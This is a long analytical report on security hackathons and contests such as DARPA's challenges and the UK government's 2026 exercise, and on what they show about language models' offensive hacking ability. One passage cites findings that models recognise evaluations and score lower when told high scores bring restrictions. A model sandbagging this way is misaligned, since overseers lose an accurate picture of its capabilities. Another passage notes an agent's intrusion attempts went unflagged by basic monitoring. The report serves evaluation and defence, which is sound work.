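# Security hackathons as a measure of what language models can do in offensive hacking

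## What these events are and what each kind can measure

A security hackathon is a time-limited event in which teams work in parallel to find flaws in software. Hackers have competed in such events since at least 1996, when the DEF CON conference held the first widely recognised contest, largely to train people and to see who was good. Machines have also competed over the past decade. Governments, researchers and AI companies now use the results to judge how much of an attacker's work a language model could take over, and how much it could help defenders. According to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, no widely accepted criteria exist for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Whoever commissions an event therefore has to decide what it will measure, mostly by choosing its format.

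### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability to gain access, data or control. If the side door of an office building fails to latch when someone closes it gently, the bad latch is a vulnerability, and pushing the door open and walking in is an exploit. Many people may know about a vulnerability without anyone having exploited it.

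A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. An N-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. However, the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, uses *zero day attack* for an attack that exploits an unknown flaw, so when a team claims ten "zero-days", it is worth asking whether it means ten vulnerabilities or ten attacks.

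A red team is a group of people authorised to attack a system in order to test it. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that runs tools and acts over many steps towards a goal, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A score always measures the model and its harness together. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) paired three models with four harnesses and found that performance varied sharply from one harness to another.

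A *finding* is a report of a possible vulnerability, which may not prove real. For example, someone might report a side door that turns out to have a guard behind it all day. Whether a finding counts as real also depends on how broadly the organisers define a vulnerability. NIST's definition includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, such as a receptionist letting in anyone who carries a large box. Teams won't find a weakness like that by reading code.

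### Four formats

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), organisers build deliberately weak programs or files and hide a text string, the flag, in each. A player who exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Tang and colleagues ran a typical 24-hour CTF on a university campus, with 17 challenges in areas such as cryptography and web security, each worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points. Because the organisers wrote every challenge, they knew exactly how much there was to find. The players also knew that each challenge had a solution, an assurance that people don't have when they attack ordinary software.

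In contests with planted vulnerabilities, organisers insert flaws of their own into software that people use. Because they know where each flaw is and of what type, they can score entrants precisely, as GovExec's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024) explained of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A commissioner can then compare teams by the share of planted flaws each one finds. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 known vulnerabilities in the 48 scored challenges of the AIxCC final, most of them made by hand. Eight of the 48 contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for new ones. Because real code also has flaws that nobody planted, the total number was unknown. A report that matches nothing on the organisers' list may therefore be a false alarm or a discovery, and it takes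 separate proof to tell which.

In some hackathons, teams search the live code that runs an organisation's services. There is no answer key listing the flaws, so a finding counts as a success if it survives checking. The British government chose this format for its 2026 hackathons because, according to UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use. Participants reported 407 findings, some of which other safeguards already covered. The format cannot show what share of all the flaws they found. The count also depends on the state of the code, since a mediocre model may find more in neglected software than a strong model finds in well-maintained software.

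Exploit contests, of which Pwn2Own is the best known, set the highest bar for a single result. Contestants must demonstrate a working attack on a product in front of judges, and they earn nothing for a flaw they can't exploit. Each success is therefore hard to dispute, but the number of successes is a poor guide to how many flaws a product has, since it may go unbroken only because no skilled contestant chose to attack it. Contestants usually prepare their attacks beforehand, so a demonstration lasting a few minutes may be the result of months of work.

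| Format | What it can measure | What counts as success | Does the organiser know how many flaws there were to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF with hidden flags | Skill at solving set security problems | Submitting the hidden string | Yes |
| Planted vulnerabilities in real code | The share of known flaws that a team or system finds in realistic software | A proven match with a planted flaw, or proof of a new one | Only the planted ones |
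| Hackathon on an organisation's own live code | Whether the method turns up real problems in this code, and at what cost | A finding that survives checking | No |
| Exploit contest before judges | Whether someone can turn a flaw into a working attack | The attack works in front of the judges | No |

The formats trade precision against realism, and I would not expect any design to escape that entirely.

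### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the hackathons of 2026

Machines began competing in security contests with DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which opened in 2014. The agency wanted systems that could find a flaw, write a repair and install it on a running network without human involvement. Communications of the ACM put the budget at $55 million. More than 100 teams signed up. In a qualifying round in June 2015, the entrants had 24 hours to examine 131 programs, and together they found vulnerabilities in 99. Seven teams advanced to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

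The final combined a CTF with a planted-flaw contest and used artificial software. Each team's machine received custom programs that contained hidden bugs and that nobody outside the organisation had analysed. It had to find the bugs and repair its own copies while looking for the same weaknesses in its rivals' copies. DARPA's *CGC* describes a score based on protecting computers on the network, scanning it for vulnerabilities and keeping the software working properly. Scoring the last of these stopped a team from securing its machines by disabling their software. Challenge authors were scored on how well their programs separated strong players from weak ones, an incentive that later organisers could copy.

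According to the log preserved in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final ran for 96 rounds over nine hours and twelve minutes, though DARPA's own accounts give "more than eight hours" in one place and "nearly twelve" in another. The evening's results were provisional. After an overnight check, DARPA (2016) confirmed that a system called Mayhem had won the $2 million first prize, but officials needed until 7 August to settle third place, even though a central referee had run every exploit and every repair.

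The organisers of DEF CON's own CTF then invited Mayhem to play against the best human teams, and adopted the machine contest's format so that it could. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, said beforehand that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem came last, though it was at times ahead of some human teams.

AIxCC followed from 2023 to 2025, using language models and replacing custom programs with real open-source code. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its finalists then searched software in use and by March 2026 had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The British hackathons took place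 that same spring, and Muncaster (2026) reported their results on 15 June in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. In the campus CTF that Tang and colleagues ran, the best agent placed second with 4,900 of 7,700 points, at a cost of $96.32.

### How a live event differs from a fixed benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers run on each new model. It is easy to repeat, and every model faces the same tasks, but it becomes less useful over time. *Agent Island* (2026) gives the two usual reasons. Once models solve the tasks reliably, the score no longer measures progress, and the longer the tasks have been around, the more likely they are to have leaked into the training data of new models. Security tests now become outdated quickly. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI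 models had beaten the most difficult cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had made.

Fresh tasks are the obvious remedy. Tang and colleagues used 17 previously unreleased challenges, written for the event with help from a security firm, so no model could have memorised a published solution. But fresh tasks can still be too easy to separate the strongest systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the makers of a competing agent, describes a CTF in which AI and human teams attempted the same 20 challenges. Their agent solved 19, and several other AI teams finished with about the same score, so the ranking among them depended on who had reached it first. To tell strong systems apart, organisers have to include some tasks that most of those systems will fail.

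A dozen teams using the same model will try different approaches, and the spread in their results gives some idea of how much depends on the user, which one laboratory testing one harness can't learn. The time limit matters because speed is part of the capability. An attack that takes an agent an hour and a person a month is a different threat from one that takes both a month.

Comparing a model with human competitors gives a result that ordinary readers can understand, but what it shows depends on who competed. The agent came second in the campus contest. Of the contest's 95 players, 41 joined the study, and of those, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never played a CTF before. The agent's placing is good evidence that it could beat most student teams on that day's problems, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with professionals.

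Using real code may have another advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments they scored lower than usual when told that high scores would bring restrictions. A model is probably less likely to recognise a test built on an ordinary repository than one built on a purpose-made puzzle, although a careless instruction could still reveal the test.

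A live event is a small sample that nobody can repeat exactly. One hard challenge in the campus CTF carried 13% of all the points, so a single lucky solve could move a team well up the table. Next year's event will have new tasks, different people and newer models, and any of these could raise scores. Organisers who want to track progress over time also need a benchmark, or at least some tasks that they keep private and reuse.

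### What an exercise held for defence shows about offence

Most of these events have a defensive purpose, but their results are still relevant to attack, because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic says its own model's ability to find and exploit flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable for repairing software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, likewise treats exploit writing as a skill useful for both attack and defense, and suggests giving vetted researchers monitored access to this capability.

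When a team finds a serious vulnerability with a model's help, that is direct evidence that an attacker with the same model, the same code and similar skill could have found it. Attackers may not meet those conditions. The British teams searched public code, which any attacker can also read, but outsiders normally can't read the private source code that a company searches. Attackers may also lack access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners and some 40 other organisations.

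Total scores also need care because they include points for skills an attacker doesn't need. The Cyber Grand Challenge rewarded machines for keeping software running, and AIxCC gave more points for repairing a flaw than for proving it existed. Anyone judging offensive ability from such a contest should ask for the discovery results separately and not use the overall ranking.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that even after someone has built an exploit, a real campaign has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its first key update, notes that an attacker may need just one critical flaw while a defender has to find and patch them all, but that an attack commonly takes several actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. A hackathon that ends when a flaw is found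 does not test any of those later actions.

A hunt for new flaws also does not cover the old ones. Xiao and colleagues write that much of the harm in the world comes from N-days, vulnerabilities that are already public and that an attacker does not need to discover. A team could search an organisation's code for a week and find nothing new, and the organisation would still be exposed to every known vulnerability it had not patched.

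## A hackathon from start to finish: the UK government's 2026 exercise

The British hackathons of spring 2026 grew out of a policy that ministers announced in January. In the statement launching it, UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the minister recalled an attack on Synnovis, which supplies pathology services to the National Health Service. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology run together, took on the job of working out how the newest AI models could help defend government systems.

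According to the UK Government case study, tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 improving quickly at security tasks. GC3 wanted to see whether that improvement carried over to real use, with officials running the models on the government's own code. It designed the exercise to test how useful the models were for defence, not to estimate what an attacker could do. Using the results to judge how dangerous the models are therefore goes further than the organisers did.

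### Public code and a free choice of method

Nine government organisations took part in weekly in-person sessions over a month. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked alongside the teams, which searched only public repositories (a repository stores a project's code and the history of its changes).

The UK government publishes new code by default, and departments have to justify exceptions. This made the exercise easy to start, because published code had been checked before release and departments could send it to a model company with little further review. For private code, someone would first have had to decide which companies could see it and on what terms.

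The choice also affects what the results mean, because public repositories may contain fewer flaws than the government's private ones if, as GC3 thinks, openness leads to cleaner code. Code also gives an incomplete picture of a running service. A weakness that looks serious in a repository may be harmless because a safeguard outside the repository stops attackers from reaching it.

GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own harnesses. Each week the teams looked at what had worked and built on it. This is a good way to find flaws, but it makes methods hard to compare, because by the last week each team's approach probably drew on the others'. A commissioner who wants to know which method is best would have to keep the teams apart for at least the first session and save their results before anyone shares ideas.

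The case study describes three approaches. One team passed every repository through a series of six agents, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A team member then checked the results by hand and dealt with the false alarms. Another team began with conventional scanners, programs that look for known kinds of error. Models then used the scanners' results as leads, looked for small weaknesses that would be serious in combination, and judged which findings were valid. In the third approach, a department turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model, so that different people could check every repository in the same way.

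People and older tools did much of the work in these approaches, and GC3 did not publish how many findings came from each.

### What the teams found

The 407 findings included critical ones such as ways to get past a login (authentication bypass), ways to see data that should have been private, and remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own programs on someone else's computer. GC3 also reported that the models could connect technical details with what a service was meant to do, and could trace a weakness from one service into another, which it said traditional scanners can't do.

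Departments checked the findings through their normal procedures and patched the critical and high-risk ones that they judged exploitable. GC3 reported that the departments had fixed every critical weakness and had found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. That lack of evidence is more reassuring if the departments' records go back a long way and they looked hard, but GC3 gave no details of either.

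The case study describes one critical flaw in a repository that supports a key government digital service. The flaw was in an old piece of the automation used for routine jobs such as testing and installing new code. It allowed someone outside the government, who had not been approved as a contributor, to run code remotely. An attacker could have used it to steal the passwords and keys available to the automation. With those, they might have been able to tamper with proposed code changes and gain the status of a trusted contributor.

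This flaw is better evidence about offence than the total of 407 because an attacker could have found it too, since the code was public and the way in was open to strangers. But GC3 described what the access could have led to and did not report that anyone had completed the attack.

### What £32 per finding leaves out

The exercise cost £13,000 in tokens, the small units of text that model companies charge for. That is about £32 per finding, or roughly £1,400 per organisation over the month.

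These figures cover only the bill for the models. They exclude attendees' wages, the time of the AISI and NCSC specialists, and the cost of building the harnesses, checking the findings and making the repairs. GC3 did not publish staff hours. If, hypothetically, an engineer who costs £50 an hour needed three hours to check each finding, checking all 407 would cost about £61,000, nearly five times the token bill. That excludes the time spent on candidates rejected before the count.

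Dividing by 407 also treats every finding as equally valuable, so the result doesn't show that a government can find a vulnerability for £32. If only half of the findings were real, new and worth fixing, the token cost of each useful one would be £64. If only one in ten were, it would be about £320. That is still small next to the cost of a serious breach, so model time would be cheap even under quite pessimistic assumptions.

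An attacker would have fewer of the other costs, because attackers don't repair anything and can stop checking once they have one flaw that serves their purpose. The token bill is therefore probably a larger share of an attacker's cost of finding a flaw, although it doesn't indicate the cost of using one.

### What GC3 did not publish

Several missing numbers limit what an outsider can conclude:

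- The number of findings that departments confirmed as both real and new. GC3 wrote that "some" were already understood and "others" previously unknown, which would be true of 400 known and seven new, or the reverse.
- The split by severity. There was more than one critical weakness, but readers can't tell whether there were three or a hundred.
- Results for each model. Without them nobody outside can check GC3's claim that the model matters less than how people use it.
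- Results from a group without AI. One team started from conventional scanners, so older tools might have turned up part of its list by themselves. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, reported a claim by the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, that models were finding flaws in government that would once have taken "weeks or months". He may well be right, but the hackathon had no published comparison that could confirm it.
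- The number of flaws that the teams missed.

GC3 also didn't report how many repositories the teams searched or how many people took part, so readers can't calculate findings per repository or per person for the first month.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a table of critical flaws by department would help attackers choose where to look. But publishing only the total number of confirmed findings, or of false alarms, would have given attackers almost no help and made the exercise far more useful to other organisers.

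The flaws that the teams missed are harder to measure, because nobody can count them directly. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported in November that a researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws. If any of these were already present in the repositories when the teams searched them, GC3 could compare the researcher's findings with the teams' and learn something about what the teams overlooked. If they were all elsewhere, the researcher's result shows only that the teams did not cover everything.

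An organiser can get a rough estimate of how many flaws remain without waiting for an outsider. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Two hackathon teams could do the same by searching the same repository separately. If the first team finds 20 real flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the first team has found two thirds of the second team's flaws. If it has also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

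The true number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, especially if they use the same model. But a low estimate is more informative than none, and a hackathon already has several teams. They would have to do this before they began to share what worked.

### The second phase and the changing headline

GC3 said a second phase would include more departments and models, and would search closed-source code, which outsiders can't read, as well as public code. Results covering two pilots appeared in December. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports a total of 1,352 findings from 548 repositories in 18 departments, and calls the exercise Project Dromos. The government again said it had fixed all the critical vulnerabilities and had no evidence of exploitation.

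The total probably includes the 407 findings from the spring, in which case the second pilot added 945. Across both pilots, that is about two and a half findings per repository. The larger number isn't evidence that the models improved, because the government searched more departments' code and would be expected to find more anyway.

The published totals also don't separate public code from closed code, though that comparison could have been the most useful result of the second phase. If teams found many more flaws per repository in closed code, that would suggest departments had been relying on secrecy to protect weak software. If the rates were similar, results from public code would be a reasonable guide to closed code. Chapman notes that the government has not broken the findings down by severity or department either.

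The government has set aside another £24 million to extend the work to more systems and services. That is more than 1,800 times the token bill for the first month. The two sums cover different things, but a commissioner drawing up a budget should give more weight to the larger one.

As the programme grew, accounts of it tended to drop the word "finding". Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* still used it for the June total, but Muncaster put "400+ Vulnerabilities" in the headline and opened by saying that the government had discovered and patched hundreds of them. GC3 had claimed only that departments had fixed the critical weaknesses and patched the high-risk ones they thought exploitable. Muncaster also called the previously unknown flaws zero-days. That is correct for any that proved real, but many readers will associate the word with flaws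 in widely used products, and these were in the government's own repositories.

Both the government and the press blurred the distinction between potential and confirmed vulnerabilities. The Cabinet Office's October press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says in its opening summary that the pilots "identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities", but a few paragraphs later calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. By December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) described the total as vulnerabilities, and iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws in government systems* (2026) called them flaws. Journalists will use whatever number they have, so an organiser who publishes the number of confirmed vulnerabilities beside the number of findings at least makes the right figure available to them.

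Counts from different exercises are also hard to compare. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's Mythos detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects, or 23 per project, about nine times the British rate per repository. The difference might come from the model, the size of the projects, the quality of their code or how readily each organiser counted something as a finding. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

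### The organisers' lessons, and a similar exercise at AISI

GC3's main lesson was that teams got the strongest results when they divided the work into narrow tasks, gave each task to a model and kept an expert involved in anything important. Teams that let a model run freely on a poorly chosen target spent money on code that hardly mattered.

GC3 also stressed triage, which means sorting findings by whether they are real, new and urgent. Agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them, so a team that reviews its results carelessly leaves the work to security staff who are already busy. GC3 considers the number of issues less important than whether triage directs people to the right ones, which is a good reason not to judge the hackathons by the figure of 407.

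The last lesson was that departments still have to fix a flaw after it is found. Every confirmed finding joined their existing queue of repairs. GC3 thinks AI can also help write patches, but people must review them, and a faster supply of patches could overwhelm the reviewers in the same way.

These are the organisers' impressions, and GC3 published no comparisons to back them. A smaller exercise does support the lesson about triage. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud research platform. They worked on a staging version, a separate copy with the same defences but no real data or users. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and they tried three methods. In the simplest, a model reviewed the source code. In another, an agent tried by itself to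 reach information on the running system that a researcher should not be able to read. In the most laborious, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An engineer who knew the system checked them and found that many were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design compromises, and others described problems that another part of the code already handled. Code review had been the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time, and only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports.

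The GC3 teams were also reading code, so their raw results probably had the same weakness. Because they filtered their findings before reporting them, AISI's experience doesn't show how many of the 407 were false. It does suggest that a commissioner should treat a model's own severity ratings as provisional and book senior engineers' time before the event starts.

Both methods that used the running system found a serious, previously unknown weakness. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. For the price of about five GC3 findings, AISI got one attack that it had seen work. A commissioner who can provide a safe copy of a system may prefer to spend the money this way.

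AISI used several models, and all of them found something worth fixing, although they had different strengths. AISI expects that they would have found more with larger token budgets.

The running system also let AISI observe whether defenders would have noticed the agent, which a search of repositories can't show. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

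## Planting flaws and keeping score: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), unlike in GC3, the organisers could count the flaws that teams missed, at least among those they had planted. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to bringing the technology into use. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, programs that look for vulnerabilities and write patches for them without human help.

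### The semifinal and the final

In the August 2024 semifinal, 42 teams competed for seven places in the final. According to OpenSSF (2024), a foundation for open-source security, their systems searched altered copies of open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. The organisers had planted 59 flaws in these copies. DARPA (2024) announced that the systems together found 22 of them and patched 15, and also found one real bug in the database engine SQLite3.

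The scored round of the final, in the summer of 2025, lasted 142.7 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects written in C or Java. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed.

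Nobody could touch the systems once the round began. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about part of the winning system, notes that a single failure could therefore stop a system from operating. DARPA held three unscored practice rounds in the preceding months so that teams could find such weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues, who later analysed the contest, credit these rounds with preventing failures in the final, although several serious ones still happened.

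### Why the organisers wrote new flaws

The AIxCC organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on old vulnerabilities, so that the types were realistic but no published answer existed. Reusing old vulnerabilities would also have given them an answer key, but models may have been trained on the public descriptions and repairs. A few of the flaws were real ones that nobody had yet made public.

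When organisers plant flaws in public software, a system can cheat by comparing the altered code with the original to see what changed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) warned that this would probably lead to disqualification, as would looking for signs that the organisers had written the code. DARPA also restricted internet access during the round. No rule can undo a model's earlier training, though, and a model trained on the original code might be able to pick out added lines.

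So that a computer could score discoveries, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets someone crash the software through a supplied entry point, which is a small program that passes data to the code under test. To claim a discovery, a system submitted data that caused a crash, and DARPA's server ran the software on that data to check whether it crashed again. Detectors in the test software stopped a program when it did certain unsafe things, so some flaws that would not normally cause a crash also counted. The planted flaws covered 34 types, from memory errors to ways of reaching files outside a permitted folder.

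The planted flaws still weren't a fair sample of natural ones. In some C projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark, the organisers deliberately made most of the flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Some of the others were artificial backdoors with the word "flag" in them, as in a CTF. Five were the same mistake repeated in one long function, and counting them as one would have reduced the total in the final from 63 to 59. The share of planted flaws that a system found is therefore a poor estimate of the share it would find in ordinary software.

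### How the points worked

Systems could score in four ways:

| Submission | What earned the points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Data that reliably caused the crash | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that stopped the crash and left the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Report check | A correct verdict on whether a supplied warning described a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Correctly linking a proof, patch or supplied warning that concerned the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

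The first three were worth less the later they were submitted. DARPA multiplied the full points by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A correct bundle of a proof and a patch added half their combined points, with up to three more points if it also included a supplied warning. DARPA deducted points for an incorrect bundle.

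DARPA then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, about 6% of its total at 50%, and about 13% at 40%.

Suppose a system submits a valid proof three hours into a 12-hour challenge. The time multiplier is 0.875, so the proof earns 1.75 points. A valid patch after six hours earns 4.5, and a correct bundle of the two adds 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If the system also submits three invalid proofs, only half of its six submissions are accurate and its total falls to about 8.8. If it instead submits no invalid proofs but links the proof to a patch for a different flaw, it finishes with about 3.1.

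The penalty for false proofs is mild compared with the trouble they cause. GC3's experience of triage suggests that a maintainer who gets one false report for every real one loses far more than 6% of the value of the real ones. DARPA wanted to leave room for experiments, which is reasonable in a research contest, but an organisation commissioning a search of its own code should probably penalise false reports more heavily.

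The test for patches was stricter. DARPA ran each patch against the organisers' proofs of that flaw and those submitted by every team. A patch that blocked only the crash its own system had found could therefore fail if a rival had triggered the same flaw in another way. Organisers of other events could copy this with little extra work, because the teams produce the test cases.

### Who found the most

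Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The scores in this table come from programme manager Carney's award slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and the spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The points for proofs and patches do not include the accuracy penalty.

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Accurate submissions | Cloud spending | Model spending |
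|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 91% | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 89% | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 44% | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 54% | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 95% | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 89% | $38,700 | $1,100 |
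| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 43% | $7,100 | $600 |

The teams rank differently on discovery, which counts only the points for proofs. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second in discovery but sixth overall because a bug in its software had spoiled its patch submissions. Trail of Bits came fifth in discovery and second overall.

42-b3yond-6ug came second in discovery after spending only about $1,100 on language models, although the spending logs are incomplete and the true figure may be higher. It spent so little because its system relied mainly on older techniques and used models only as assistants. A good discovery score in this contest is therefore not enough to show that a language model is good at finding flaws.

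The accuracy penalty decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty, but lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind. Theori received $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

### 54 out of how many?

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. At the award ceremony, Carney gave the number of planted flaws as 70. The organisers later reviewed their count and reduced it to 63, as an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains. The change made the same performance look considerably better:

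| | Out of 70 | Out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Found (54) | 77% | 86% |
| Patched (43) | 61% | 68% |

It is unclear from the note what was wrong with the other seven. Both sets of percentages are still being quoted, so anyone using one should also give the denominator. The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they identified, but DARPA's own article mistakenly gives 68% as the share of vulnerabilities "identified" that were patched.

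The 54 is also a combined total, and as far as the published scores show, no team found that many planted flaws by itself. A proof earned at most two points, so Team Atlanta's 79.7 points mean that it proved at least 40 flaws, some of which may have been real ones that nobody planted. The combined figure measures what seven different systems can find between them, so estimating what one attacker could do with one system requires the results for each team.

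DARPA also compared the 86% with the 37% found in the semifinal and took the increase as a sign of how far the technology had advanced. The systems had surely improved in a year, but the two percentages don't show by how much, because the final used different projects and different flaws, including many that the organisers had made easy to find.

### What a success cost

During the final, computing and model use cost $359,000, including $82,000 for the models. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

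The comparison is misleading. Carney's slides show that a "task success" could be a proof, a patch, a report check or a bundle, so seven systems could each score four successes on the same flaw. A company normally pays only one bounty per flaw, and only if the flaw is new to it. Dividing $359,000 by the 54 distinct planted flaws gives about $6,650 each, more than 40 times the figure used in the comparison.

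The $152 is also difficult to reproduce. If DARPA divided the whole $359,000 by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 of them. But the scoreboard is consistent with only about 700 scoring submissions, because each proof earned at least one point, each patch at least three and each correct report check at least half a point, and Zhang and colleagues counted 91 correct bundles. DARPA may have included duplicates that earned no points, or it may have divided only the model bill, which would imply about 540 successes.

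But $6,650 overestimates the cost per flaw of running a single system, since it includes the cost of finding the same flaws up to seven times and of patching them. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and proved at least 40 flaws, so it paid at most about $2,600 for each. By the same reasoning, 42-b3yond-6ug paid at most about $1,100. None of these figures includes the two years teams spent building their systems or the organisers' work planting the flaws.

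Costs have since fallen and the work has become harder. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that validated 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for model use, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. The pipeline also assessed whether the vulnerabilities could be exploited, which AIxCC did not require.

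### Three counts of the real flaws

Systems could also score by finding flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced in August 2025 that they had found 18, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Woeste's account for OpenSSF, *Hack to the Future*, gives 27.

Part of the difference probably comes from counting at different stages. DARPA announced its number while disclosure to the maintainers was still under way. Woeste's 27 are the issues that a security company, Ada Logics, reproduced after several rounds of testing. Grouping may explain some of the rest, since people who disagree about whether two crashes have the same cause will get different totals from the same results. The published accounts don't reconcile the numbers, so these explanations are guesses.

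Even the highest count, 27, includes some issues that Woeste writes were not security concerns. The developers of Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect errors of any kind when it processes a document, so they don't treat such an error as a security flaw. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests open-source software, had already found one issue, but the project had not fixed it. Maintainers had fixed others before the engineers got to them.

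The type of flaw also matters when judging danger. Of the ten C flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list, four were arithmetic errors and two were buffer overflows, in which a program writes or reads past the end of a block of memory. Attackers have often used buffer overflows to take control of software. Many of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory, which could let an attacker shut down a service but would not normally let them take it over.

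### What an ordinary fuzzer could do

A fuzzer is a program that feeds software many random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Security teams used fuzzers long before language models existed. Nobody can tell how much AI contributed to finding the 54 flaws without knowing how many of the 63 planted flaws a fuzzer alone would have found.

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer after the contest because DARPA had not entered one. They tested only the entry points that led to a planted flaw, gave each one 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34 out of 63.

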